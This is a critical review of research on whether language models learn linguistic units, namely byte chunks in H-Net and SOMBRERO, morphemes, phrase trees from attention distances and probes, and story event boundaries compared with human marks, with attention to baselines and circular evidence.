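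A cut is a yes-or-no step, which ordinary training cannot adjust gradually. Hwang and colleagues therefore blend the main network's output for an uncertain chunk with its output for earlier chunks, so that the prediction changes gradually with p(t). They also add a term to the training objective that pulls the average chunk size towards a target. Without it, the model might keep nearly every byte or merge too many. The researchers thus influence the number of boundaries but do not fix it. The one-stage models had a target of six bytes per chunk and ended up with slightly under five.

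### Built-in and read-out boundaries

The erasure score and H-Net's routing module both compute boundaries from hidden states, but moving the boundaries in the segmentation by Feucht and colleagues would not change the text Llama produces. Moving a boundary in H-Net changes which hidden states reach the main network, which can change the output. H-Net's chunks are therefore units that the model uses by construction. This claim is not circular, because it is based on how the network is built rather than on a pattern found in its activity.

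The claim that H-Net uses its chunks by construction is also modest, because the same is true of a comparison model that Hwang and colleagues built to cut after every six bytes regardless of content. Llama also uses its tokens by construction, yet it combines "un", "h" and "appiness" into one word. H-Net's main network may likewise combine chunks into other units. The text that a chunk represents is not entirely fixed either. If there is a boundary at a space, the hidden state passed to the main network can summarise the word before the space, while the main network's output helps to predict the word after it.

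Low similarity across boundaries isn't evidence that the chunks are meaningful, because H-Net defines boundaries by low similarity. Hwang and colleagues chose the cosine rule because they expected neighbouring states to differ where the meaning shifts. They describe the chunking as learned "without any heuristics", but Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that H-Net's starting values already favour boundaries between dissimilar bytes. Their own method, which has no such preference, tries out boundaries at random and reinforces those that lead to better predictions. They report that these boundaries also align closely with semantic ones in models of about 100 million parameters.

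### What the boundaries look like

In the English passage that Hwang and colleagues use as an illustration, the one-stage model cuts mostly at spaces. They also trained a two-stage model, in which a second routing module groups the first stage's chunks into larger ones. This model's first stage cuts at spaces and at the first few characters of each word, and its second stage produces words and short groups of words, including "the backbone" and "such as".

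Cutting at spaces is weak evidence that the model has found words, because a space is always the same byte and a rule that cuts at that byte would make the same cuts. A version of the passage with some spaces removed gives better evidence. The one-stage model often still cut between the words, so it was not just reacting to the space character. But this is a single passage, and Hwang and colleagues did not count how often it happened. They based their statement that H-Net discovers "semantically coherent units" on their own inspection of such illustrations.

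H-Net's prediction results give firmer support to a narrower claim, that word-like chunks helped the model predict text better than arbitrary chunks of the same average length. Two versions of H-Net had the same design and an average chunk length of six bytes, but one cut after every sixth byte and the other at spaces and similar characters. Their predictions were measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The version that cut at spaces reached 0.755 and the other 0.780.

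The learned boundaries did no better than the space rule in English. The one-stage model matched the rule's score of 0.755, and among larger models the rule was slightly ahead, at 0.726 against 0.728 (lower scores are better). In Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, the two-stage model was clearly better than the rule, at 0.703 against 0.748.

### Boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict

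The start of a word is usually harder to predict than the rest of it, so a model could cut near spaces without responding to meaning. Hwang and colleagues themselves explain the cuts at the first characters of words by saying that the remaining characters are easy to predict once the first ones are known.

*SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea into an account of where boundaries should fall. Each boundary triggers another step of the large main network, and this extra computation is most useful where the next byte is hard to predict. The paper measures how well a model follows this principle with a ratio called boundary enrichment, B. The surprisal of a byte is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so unexpected bytes have high surprisal. B is the average surprisal of the bytes that come right after a boundary position, divided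 by the average surprisal of all bytes. A value of 1 means that the bytes after boundaries are, on average, no harder to predict than bytes overall.

Suppose the word "cat" follows a space, and the surprisals of "c", "a", "t" and the next space are 4, 2, 1 and 1 (again invented), with an average of 2. For a boundary on the space before "cat", we use the surprisal of "c", so B is 4/2 = 2. For a boundary on the "c", we use the surprisal of "a", so B is 2/2 = 1.

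Neitemeier and colleagues trained their own H-Net and changed it step by step into a new model, SOMBRERO:

| Model | Bits per byte | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized chunks | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| H-Net | 0.670 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with blending at every byte | 0.657 | 2.61 |
| SOMBRERO | 0.657 | 3.04 |
| Larger H-Net | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| Larger SOMBRERO | 0.613 | 3.13 |

As a baseline, they shifted each model's boundaries along the text, keeping their number and spacing the same. Even the smaller H-Net's value of 1.19 was far above this chance level, but it was still low. Neitemeier and colleagues attribute the low value to where the model placed its boundaries. Their H-Net tended to place them on the first letter of a word rather than on the space before it, so the extra computation went into predicting the second letter.

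The original H-Net placed most of its boundaries at spaces. Neitemeier and colleagues trained their H-Net on German, code and mathematics as well as English, and gave the chunk-size target more weight. Two models of the same design can evidently learn boundaries that differ by one byte, and that shift could change a boundary F1 from 1 to 0.

SOMBRERO's high values of B are partly circular, because its training objective includes a term that raises the boundary probability wherever the model predicted the next byte poorly, and B measures whether boundaries fall in such places. The models without this term are better evidence, because nothing in their training directly rewarded boundaries at unpredictable bytes. Among these, H-Net with the changed blending still reached a B of 2.61, and the larger H-Net reached 2.00.

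SOMBRERO's higher B seems to have done little to improve its predictions, so predictability may not be all that matters. At the smaller size, SOMBRERO predicted text better than H-Net, but nearly all of the gain came from the changed blending. At the larger size, the two models tied despite their different boundaries. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that a stronger encoder and decoder make the exact placement less important.

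They also doubt that the cosine rule's success comes from detecting shifts in meaning. At the start of training, the cosine of two vectors with many dimensions is usually close to 0, so all the boundary probabilities are close to 0.5. The rule can produce confident boundaries only after the encoder has learned something useful, and this delay may be why training is stable. With the changed blending, a simpler formula that uses one hidden state at a time did almost as well (0.6578 bits per byte, compared with 0.6571).

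Text without words helps to separate the two accounts. On a string that repeats the digits 1 to 9, SOMBRERO placed boundaries near the beginning and then stopped, except where a digit was missing. It did much the same with the alphabet when the letter "e" was left out. These strings contain no words or phrases, so the boundaries here follow predictability. But these are single examples from a model that was trained to place boundaries this way. SOMBRERO also placed a boundary at the second character of every text, so position has some effect too.

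### Comparisons with morphemes

Several papers relate learned chunks to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, changed H-Net's training so that the target chunk size rises from 5 to 6.5 bytes. This slightly improved predictions, from 0.766 to 0.760 bits per byte in their largest model. They also conclude that the boundaries align with "meaningful morphological structures", but they base this on one illustrated text and give no boundary score. There, an ordinary H-Net cuts "checking" after "ch" and divides "model" into three pieces, while the new version keeps both words whole. The new version therefore matches words better, but it misses the morpheme boundary between "check" and "ing".

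*ReconSpan* (2026) gives a similar illustration but draws a more cautious conclusion. Its method compresses text into codes and starts a new chunk where a decoder can no longer reconstruct enough of the preceding tokens from a single code. In its example, one boundary separated "Mongol" from "Empire", and others fell inside words or next to punctuation. The paper states that the example does not establish that the boundaries align with linguistic structure.

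Two studies measured how well the model's boundaries match morphemes, and their results differ widely. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-NET++*, adapted H-Net to Persian, whose words often contain several morphemes. They marked morpheme boundaries by hand in 2,000 sentences. Their model, H-Net++, reached an F1 of 0.738, compared with 0.684 for the original H-Net and 0.312 for a model with fixed-size chunks.

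The training objective of H-Net++ includes a term that pulls its boundaries towards those of a rule-based analyser of Persian morphemes, although Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write that it learned these segments without explicit morphological supervision. The hand-marked boundaries are an independent reference, but the score can't show that H-Net++ discovered morphemes by itself. The original H-Net presumably had no such term, so its score of 0.684 is better evidence.

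Even this figure lacks an important baseline. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama do not report the score of a simple rule that cuts at every space and every zero-width non-joiner. Persian writers often put this invisible character between the parts of a word, for example between "ketab" (book) and the plural ending "ha", so the rule might score well without using any information about morphemes.

In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small H-Nets on 18 languages, including Persian. The H-Nets' boundaries had an F1 below 0.1 against morpheme boundaries in every language. A subword segmental language model, which learns by considering all the ways of dividing a word into short pieces, reached about 0.26 in Telugu and 0.65 in Hindi, so a model can come much closer to morphemes while learning to predict text.

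The comparison favours the second model because it can only produce pieces of words, while an H-Net chunk may cover several words and leave no boundary inside any of them. The scoring also gives no credit for a boundary that is close to the correct position, so dividing "reaping" into "rea" and "ping" scores 0.

For Persian, the gap between 0.684 and less than 0.1 probably has several causes. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's version of the original H-Net had 248 million parameters, while Vemula and Krishnamurthy's models had about 3 million. The hand-marked sentences may also have included boundaries between words, which are much easier to find than boundaries inside words. Neither study tested the large English models that Hwang and colleagues described as finding coherent units, so the claim about those models still depends on inspection.

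## Phrases drawn from distances between word representations

Words also combine into groups that work as single units, which linguists call constituents, or phrases. Phrases can contain other phrases. In "the cat chased a mouse", "a mouse" is part of the larger phrase "chased a mouse". A single row of boundaries can't represent this nesting, so linguists draw it as a tree. A treebank is a collection of sentences with such trees. The Penn Treebank, which includes articles from the Wall Street Journal, is the usual reference for English.

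Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, tried to obtain similar trees from language models not trained to produce them. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, which were leading models at the time.

### From distances to a tree

The method first computes the syntactic distance between each pair of neighbouring words, which measures how much their representations differ. It splits the sentence at the largest distance, then splits each part the same way until only single words are left.

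Suppose the distances between adjacent words in "the cat chased a mouse" are 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The largest is 0.7, between "cat" and "chased", so the first split gives "the cat" and "chased a mouse". The largest distance in the second part is 0.5, between "chased" and "a", so the next split separates "chased" from "a mouse". The result is [the cat] [chased [a mouse]], the same tree a linguist would draw.

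Kim and colleagues represented each word by its hidden state or its attention distribution. If a word had several tokens, they averaged the hidden state over them. The attention distribution lists how much weight the model gives each word in the sentence when updating a given word's representation. Attention distributions gave the best trees for seven of the eight models, so most of the results below are about attention.

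The procedure would build a tree even from random distances, so showing that a model represents phrases requires comparing the tree with an independent reference.

### The right-branching baseline

The example tree has three inner phrases, not counting single words and the whole sentence: "the cat", "chased a mouse" and "a mouse". A rule that always splits off the first word gives the right-branching tree [the [cat [chased [a mouse]]]], which recovers "chased a mouse" and "a mouse" without using a model. The opposite rule, which always splits off the last word, recovers only "the cat". There are 14 possible binary trees over five words, and one drawn at random recovers one phrase on average.

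Right-branching trees do well because English tends to put the word that introduces a phrase first, as in "eat food" or "to Canada". Kim and colleagues compared their trees with the Penn Treebank using F1, calculated over phrases instead of boundaries and multiplied by 100. The table also shows the percentage of each type of phrase that the trees recovered:

| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses | Adverb phrases |
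|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | 23 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Left-branching | 8.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Right-branching | 39.4 | 24 | 71 | 68 | 38 |
| Untrained XLNet-base (attention) | 20.1 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 26 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 56 | 26 | 35 | 68 |
| XLNet-base with added bias | 48.3 | 53 | 50 | 62 | 74 |

Only XLNet-base beat the right-branching rule, by 0.7 points. The larger GPT-2 tied with the rule, and the other six models scored between 32.4 and 38.1. By overall score, these models offered almost no improvement over a fixed rule.

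The results for separate phrase types are more favourable to the models. XLNet-base found more than twice as many noun phrases as the right-branching rule and far more adverb phrases, but it missed most verb phrases and clauses. It was best at short phrases, and some of this success may depend on individual words. Kim and colleagues found that, in the attention patterns, words such as "ago", "too" and "far" stood out from their neighbours, which could be enough to mark an adverb phrase.

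### What the added bias contributes

Kim and colleagues then increased the distances near the beginning of each sentence, which pushes the trees towards right-branching. They added 1.5 times the sentence's average distance to the first distance, then reduced the addition in equal steps to zero for the last. In the example, the average is 0.375, so the distances become 0.76, 1.08, 0.69 and 0.10, but the tree stays the same.

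This raised the scores of the eight models by 2.9 to 10.2 points, to between 41.3 and 48.3. For XLNet-base, the gain came mainly from verb phrases and clauses. But if all the original distances were equal, the bias alone would produce a right-branching tree, which scores 39.4. The models' own distances therefore add only 1.9 to 8.9 points to what the bias achieves by itself.

The algorithm that turns distances into trees can also favour right-branching trees without researchers noticing. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which a series of earlier papers had used. It could build only a fraction of the possible trees and favoured right-branching ones, which inflated the scores for English. Kim and colleagues chose a different algorithm for this reason. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained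 Language Models* (2020) later found almost no preference for either direction in an algorithm that splits by distance.

### Annotated sentences as a hidden source of help

Kim and colleagues used trees to choose which layer or attention head to use in each model, though they did not train the models on trees. A model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has 36 combinations of layer and distance measure for hidden states and another 312 combinations for attention, counting the average of each layer's heads as an extra head. For each model, the team chose the combination that scored best on the treebank's validation section of 1,700 annotated sentences, then reported its score on a separate test section.

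The test sentences were new, so the place to look was not chosen and scored on the same sentences. But the result is partly supervised, because it comes from whichever of 348 places best matched linguists' trees. The untrained XLNet did not have the same advantage, because its score is an average over the distance measures.

The best layer also varied between datasets. For XLNet-base it was layer 9 on the Penn Treebank but layer 1 on MNLI, a collection of shorter sentences with trees from an automatic parser. The layer 9 setting did almost equally well on MNLI, with an F1 of 39.2, so the choice of layer 1 is weak evidence of where the model represents phrases. Right-branching trees reached an F1 of 51.9 on MNLI, higher than any of the eight models without the added bias.

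Kim and colleagues also trained a linear layer on the treebank to compute distances from XLNet-base's hidden states. The F1 was 65.1 for XLNet's best layer and 41.2 for an untrained copy of the model. This gap is good evidence that learning to predict text adds information about phrases. But even the untrained copy, with its trained linear layer, did slightly better than the pretrained model had done without one, which shows how much annotated sentences can contribute.

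Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, measured the value of this help for four "unsupervised" parsers, programs that learn to produce trees from plain text. Developers had used annotated sentences only to choose the parsers' settings or to decide when to stop training. Shi and colleagues varied the number of these sentences and also trained an ordinary supervised parser on the same ones. The table gives F1 for two of the four parsers and for the supervised one:

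| Annotated sentences available | 0 | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, tuned on them | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| DIORA, tuned on them | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Supervised parser, trained on them | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |

Fifteen sentences raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points but DIORA's by only about one. With 55 sentences, the supervised parser beat all four unsupervised ones. Shi and colleagues recommend either choosing settings without using trees or comparing the result with a parser trained on the same trees.

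*Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) takes the first approach. It ranks a model's attention heads by a score that needs no annotated sentences and combines the highest-ranked ones. The paper avoids using a treebank partly because annotation is costly and partly because a model might have learned valid phrases that do not follow the annotators' guidelines. Choosing heads by their match with the treebank would hide those phrases.

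### Testing phrases by changing the sentence

Linguists identify phrases with methods such as the constituency test, not by measuring distances. In this test, they change part of a sentence and judge whether the result is still grammatical. For example, replacing "the cat" with "it" in "the cat chased a mouse" gives "it chased a mouse", which is grammatical. Replacing "cat chased" with "it" gives "the it a mouse", which is not, so "cat chased" is probably not a phrase.

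Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated this method. Their program applies eight changes to every span of words in a sentence, such as replacing the span with "it" or "did so", moving it to the front, or repeating it after "and". A version of RoBERTa estimates the probability that each altered sentence is grammatical, and the span's score is the average of these eight probabilities. The program chooses the tree whose spans have the highest total score.

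Cao and colleagues trained RoBERTa as the judge on five million real sentences along with corrupted ones, for example with shuffled or missing words. This gave an F1 of 48.2. They then treated the program's own trees as correct and adjusted the judge to agree with them, repeating this on further batches of sentences. The final F1 was 62.8, averaged over four runs, compared with 39.5 for right-branching trees in their evaluation. They used no annotated sentences to choose settings or decide when to stop.

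The treebank provided an outside check, since a program trained on its own output could become consistent in its mistakes. The tests were also essential. When the team applied the same refinement without them, to a randomly initialised network that scored spans directly, F1 stayed at about 12.

The tests came from linguistics, but the judge did not always apply them as a linguist would. "Did so" normally replaces a verb phrase, as in "the cat did so", but the judge accepted it in place of 17% of prepositional phrases before refinement and 73% afterwards. Before refinement, the team also tried a judge trained on linguists' verdicts about sentences. It was much better at recognising grammatical sentences, but it produced trees that scored about 6 points lower. The judge's verdicts are therefore useful for finding phrases but are not reliable judgements of grammar.

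The score of 62.8 shows that a procedure built from linguistic tests and a retrained language model can find many of the phrases that linguists mark. This is also a different kind of claim from the one Kim and colleagues investigated, and it leaves open whether the original RoBERTa divides sentences into these phrases when it predicts words.

### A reference with its own theory

The Penn Treebank is independent of all these models, so agreement well above the baselines is informative. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the treebank follows one theory of grammar. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (Momen, 2024) describes a common alternative, dependency grammar, which links individual words instead of grouping them into phrases. Annotators who follow the same theory can also disagree.

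The treebank's conventions affect scores. Its trees are often flat, with three or more parts side by side, whereas the methods described here always split a phrase in two. According to Cao and colleagues, the best possible set of two-way trees would score only 84.3. Shi and colleagues point out that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that don't match the treebank's, and suggest testing whether the trees help with tasks such as translation.

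This argument can become circular if it is used to excuse every low score. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) extracted trees from BERT by hiding words and measuring how this changed its representations of other words. The trees matched linguists' trees only slightly better than simple baselines did. The paper calls them BERT's "natural" syntax, but that is circular without separate evidence that BERT uses these groupings.

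Some of this evidence is behavioural. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told people and ChatGPT about a man who shortens "She had an idea" to "she had", and asked how he would shorten another sentence. Shortening "We put some orders together" to "We put together" removes a whole phrase, "some orders", but shortening it to "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not a phrase. Both people and ChatGPT removed whole phrases more often than chance. On a set of matched sentences, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, and ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese.

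A small neural network given only the words' properties and positions did no better than chance after one example, and needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT. The researchers also built trees from the deletions, and these matched the treebank more closely than chance. The trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions, but this figure is partly circular, because the procedure chose whichever tree accounted for the most. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* lists the study as a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study mainly used GPT-3.5, and it shows that phrases guided the model's answers, but not how its hidden states represent them.

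### Phrase structure in newer studies

Some researchers still draw trees from raw distances. According to *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026), the tool presented in *StructLens* (2026) links the hidden states at each layer into a tree based on the distances between them. But any set of points can be linked this way, so these trees need an outside comparison as much as the earlier ones did.

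Many studies now use structural probes, which learn a distance instead of using the raw distance between hidden states. Researchers train the probe, a linear map, on sentences annotated with dependency trees, so that the distance between two words' transformed hidden states approximates the number of links between them in the tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used such probes on BERT and found that small structures appear in the lower layers and combine into larger ones in the higher layers.

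Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how well probes recovered each type of grammatical link in five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did well on links within fixed expressions but poorly on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words, then levelled off. None of these patterns appeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. Kim and colleagues had also found short phrases easier to recover than clauses, so a single score for "syntax" can hide large differences between types of unit.

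*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) avoids choosing between theories of grammar by training models on text generated by a known artificial grammar, so the correct tree of each sentence is certain. In both 6-layer and 12-layer models, linear probes could read even the deepest hidden part of the tree from layers beyond the middle. This shows that models of this kind can represent such trees, though English has no known grammar that would provide an equally certain reference.

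In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (September 2026), Liu, Srinivasan and Penn looked for linguistic organisation across layers without training a probe. They compared the direction of each token's hidden state with the directions and lengths of the other hidden states in the text. They call a token a repelling magnet if the states that point in a similar direction tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those states tend to be long. In five models, including Llama3.2-3B, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was".

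They then set strong magnets to zero in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks. In the first layer, removing repelling magnets reduced accuracy at labelling parts of speech to 7%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of random tokens. It reduced accuracy at judging sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) to 61%, compared with 78% for random tokens. In the last layer, removing attracting magnets reduced accuracy at judging sentiment to 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens, but hardly affected accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

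These results concern classes of words, not phrases. The random tokens also included content words, so the comparison does not separate the effect of being a magnet from the effect of being a function word. Removing function words that are not strong magnets would be a better control.

More direct evidence about sentence structure in recent models comes from Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They studied 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and compared questions such as these:

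- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The annotation scheme used to train the probes puts the last verb and its subject ("him" or "he") one link apart in all three questions. But compared with the first question, the probes placed the two words further apart in the second and closer together in the third. This happened in all 13 models, at a majority of layers. The probes cannot simply be reproducing the annotation, because the annotated distance does not change. Chen and Chin had predicted the pattern from phase theory, which holds that sentences are built in stages, but other theories might predict it too.

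For this comparison, they give the share of layers that show an effect. They call it "opportunistic" to report only the layer where the effect is strongest. In a related comparison of the same three kinds of question, the two effects they measured peaked at different layers in each of the 13 models.

Finally, Chen and Chin swapped the hidden states of verbs such as "expect" and "think" between questions, leaving the words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the last verb and its subject closer together and "what" and that subject further apart, or the reverse, as the theory predicts. The hidden state of the earlier verb therefore affects how these models represent the clause that follows. Chen and Chin measured the effect only on later hidden states and leave open whether the models' output depends on it.

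## Story events and search phrases: how stable human boundaries are

The annotators of the Penn Treebank followed one theory of grammar. For many other units, such as the events in a story or the phrases in a search query, there is no such theory, and people have to rely on their own sense of where a unit ends. *More than a moment* (Yates, Sherman and Yousif, 2023) points out that psychologists have no agreed definition of an event. Researchers nevertheless use the boundaries people mark as an independent reference for language models, so we need to know how closely different people agree on them.

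### How people mark events in a story

In *Moment-by-moment tracking of naturalistic learning and its underlying hippocampo-cortical interactions*, 205 people listened to a story and pressed the space bar whenever they thought one natural and meaningful unit had ended and another had begun. For each listener, the researchers gave every moment of the story a 1 if the listener had pressed the key within the surrounding second, and a 0 otherwise. The average over all listeners is a curve showing the share who perceived a boundary at each moment.

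To compare a model with such a curve, researchers often reduce it to a list of boundaries. Suppose four listeners mark boundaries at the ends of sentences. The first marks sentences 4 and 9, the second 4, 9 and 12, the third 4 and 7, and the fourth only 4. One common rule keeps the most popular boundaries, up to the average number marked per listener. The average here is two, so the rule keeps the boundaries after sentences 4 and 9. Another rule keeps every boundary that anyone marked, which gives four. This list can only grow as more people take part, because it includes everyone's stray marks.

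### Asking a model for event boundaries

Researchers can get boundaries from a language model by asking for them, by measuring its prediction error, or by examining its hidden states. Michelmann, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. The resulting boundaries resembled the ones marked by people who had listened to the stories.

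In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) used the same prompt with GPT-4 and Llama 3.0. They also had 20 people read three stories of about 1,500 words each from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, printed without paragraph breaks. The readers drew a line between two words wherever they felt a large event had ended. They had practised on another story by marking the smallest events first and then larger ones. Each model divided each story 20 times at each of three temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

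At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4 placed about as many boundaries as the readers did. Llama 3.0 placed more at every temperature. GPT-4 also tended to find the boundaries that many readers had marked and to miss the ones that few had marked.

Eleven other people then judged marks that the researchers had printed in the stories. Some marks were GPT-4's boundaries and others were near the middle of an event, but all were at the ends of sentences, so the raters could not use punctuation to tell them apart. The raters were fairly confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real. They were undecided, on average, about the marks near the middle of events, which suggests that people do not reliably reject a doubtful boundary once it is marked for them.

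GPT-4 may have had an advantage over the readers. The memoir appeared in 2016, so its training data may have included these chapters with their original paragraph breaks, which the readers did not have.

### Why people agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another

In February 2025, Panela and colleagues reported that human event segmentation was "more consistent with LLMs than among humans themselves". They based this on two comparisons, and how each one pools the marks affects the result.

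For the first comparison, the researchers turned each reader's marks into a series of zeros and ones, with one number per word. They correlated this series with the average of the other 19 readers, and then with the average of a model's 20 runs. At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4's average generally correlated more strongly with a reader's series than the other readers' average did.

Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a pooled series carries less noise than one person's. If the series of any two readers have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between one reader and the average of n others is

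r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

Suppose the correlation r between two readers is 0.25 (an invented value). A reader's correlation would then be 0.46 with the average of 19 others and 0.50 with the average of an unlimited number. A model that reproduced exactly what readers have in common would also reach 0.50. That is twice the correlation with another individual and slightly higher than the correlation with the average of the other 19, even though the model had only captured the readers' consensus.

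Panela and colleagues used the average of 19 readers, which avoided the larger of these two gaps, but the smaller one may still have contributed. GPT-4's runs were very similar at low temperatures, so their average contained fewer stray marks than the readers' average.

The second comparison has a more serious weakness. Panela and colleagues repeatedly split the readers into two groups of ten and drew ten of the model's runs. They counted every peak in a group's average as a boundary, however few people had marked it. To compare two groups, they divided the number of boundaries the groups shared by the number in whichever group had fewer.

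This score favours a group with a short list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first ten readers mark 30 different places between them, the other ten mark 28, and 15 places are on both lists. The two groups of readers then score 15 out of 28, or 54%. If ten runs of GPT-4 mark only 12 places and 10 of these are among the first group's 30, the score is 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though GPT-4 found only 10 of the first group's boundaries and the other readers found 15.

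The results fit this explanation. At low temperatures, where GPT-4's runs were most alike, it matched the two groups of readers better than they matched each other. At the highest temperature, its boundaries were more numerous and more scattered, and the two groups matched each other better than they matched GPT-4. They also matched each other better than they matched Llama 3.0 at any temperature. The statistical test treated the 100 random splits per story as separate data points even though they all reused the same 20 people, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

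The study is still good evidence that GPT-4 can find the event boundaries that many readers agree on. Some researchers already use GPT-4's boundaries instead of human marks. *Neural Signatures of Engagement and Event Segmentation during Story Listening*, for example, uses them to analyze brain activity. This saves a lot of work, but scoring a language model against such boundaries would risk circularity, because a language model also produced them.

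### Event boundaries and prediction error

GPT-4 can mark events when asked, as people did, but this does not show that it divides a story into events when it is only predicting the next word. Prediction error comes from next-word prediction itself. According to a leading theory in psychology, people perceive a new event when their predictions suddenly fail. *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (Kumar et al., 2023) tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

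Kumar and colleagues compared two measures based on the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to possible next words. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the word that came next, while Bayesian surprise measures how abruptly the predictions as a whole change. A rare adjective can have high surprisal without changing what is likely to follow, whereas a common word such as "later" may change it a lot.

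Participants listened to three stories and marked the event boundaries. These boundaries coincided with brief rises in Bayesian surprise but not in surprisal. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* adds that Bayesian surprise predicted the boundaries more reliably than entropy, which measures how uncertain the predictions are.

Neitemeier and colleagues used surprisal to judge where H-Net should place its boundaries, and it worked reasonably well for chunks about the size of a word. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that surprisal would be a poor guide to the events in a story. Their listeners marked event boundaries without using GPT-2, so the match between those boundaries and Bayesian surprise is not circular. But this finding is about people, with GPT-2 used to measure surprise, and it leaves open whether GPT-2 itself treats events as units. Prediction error probably doesn't fully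 explain where people perceive event boundaries, since other experiments have found them at changes that were entirely predictable.

### Asking compared with measuring distances

Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026), in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, compared a model's answers with distances between representations. They numbered the gaps between the sentences of a document and asked GPT-3.5 to list the gaps where the topic changed. For the other method, they used SentenceBERT, a model that turns each sentence into one list of numbers, and placed boundaries where a sentence was least similar to the five before it. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for near misses:

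| Method | Ten articles divided by the researchers | Wikipedia articles | Unrelated Wikipedia sections joined together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| SentenceBERT distances | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| A boundary every five sentences | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The distances worked best when the topic changed abruptly from one unrelated section to another. Within ordinary Wikipedia articles, they did worse than cutting after every fifth sentence. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute some of the errors to a later step that merged short segments and split long ones, which often moved a boundary by one sentence. They queried GPT-3.5 in 2023, and newer models may do better. The ten hand-divided articles are a very small sample, and the people who divided them also designed the prompt.

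### Sentence endings in Qwen3-4B

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) looked for boundaries in the hidden states of Qwen3-4B by measuring the cosine distance between the hidden states of neighbouring words in written English stories. Both this distance and surprisal peaked at the first word of a new sentence.

The hidden states around the last word of the sentence also varied in more independent directions than elsewhere, and the path from one word's state to the next became straighter there. He and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a reorganisation of the model's representations when a sentence is complete.

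Punctuation could produce much of this pattern. The model received the stories with their punctuation, which also determined where the sentences ended. When a full stop followed a word, He and colleagues averaged the full stop's hidden state into the word's. In "He left. Nobody noticed", the state for "left" is therefore partly that of a full stop, and the distance from "left" to "Nobody" is partly the distance from a full stop to a word.

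This averaging cannot fully explain why the distance peaked after the boundary, since it should also affect the previous distance, between "He" and "left". But "Nobody" has a capital letter and comes directly after a full stop, and a model could respond to both without representing that a sentence is complete. This problem is even worse for the changes at the last word, because that word's state includes the full stop.

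He and colleagues do not report a run without punctuation. A simple control would be to remove the full stops and capital letters and check whether the peak remains, much as Hwang and colleagues removed spaces from a passage to test H-Net. Researchers could also insert full stops in the middle of sentences, or leave the punctuation in place but exclude its hidden states from the average. Testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B would show how much of the pattern comes from the text alone.

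The same study also reanalysed boundary marks made by 50 people who had listened to 97 extracts of natural speech while following a transcript without sentence punctuation. Listeners were more likely to mark a boundary when fewer grammatical links remained open, as when a verb already has its object. For each increase of one standard deviation in the number of open links, the odds of a mark fell by about 31%. The effect remained after He and colleagues accounted for the strength of grammatical boundaries and for cues in the speaker's voice. This is evidence that listeners can perceive boundaries without punctuation, but there is no matching evidence for Qwen3-4B.

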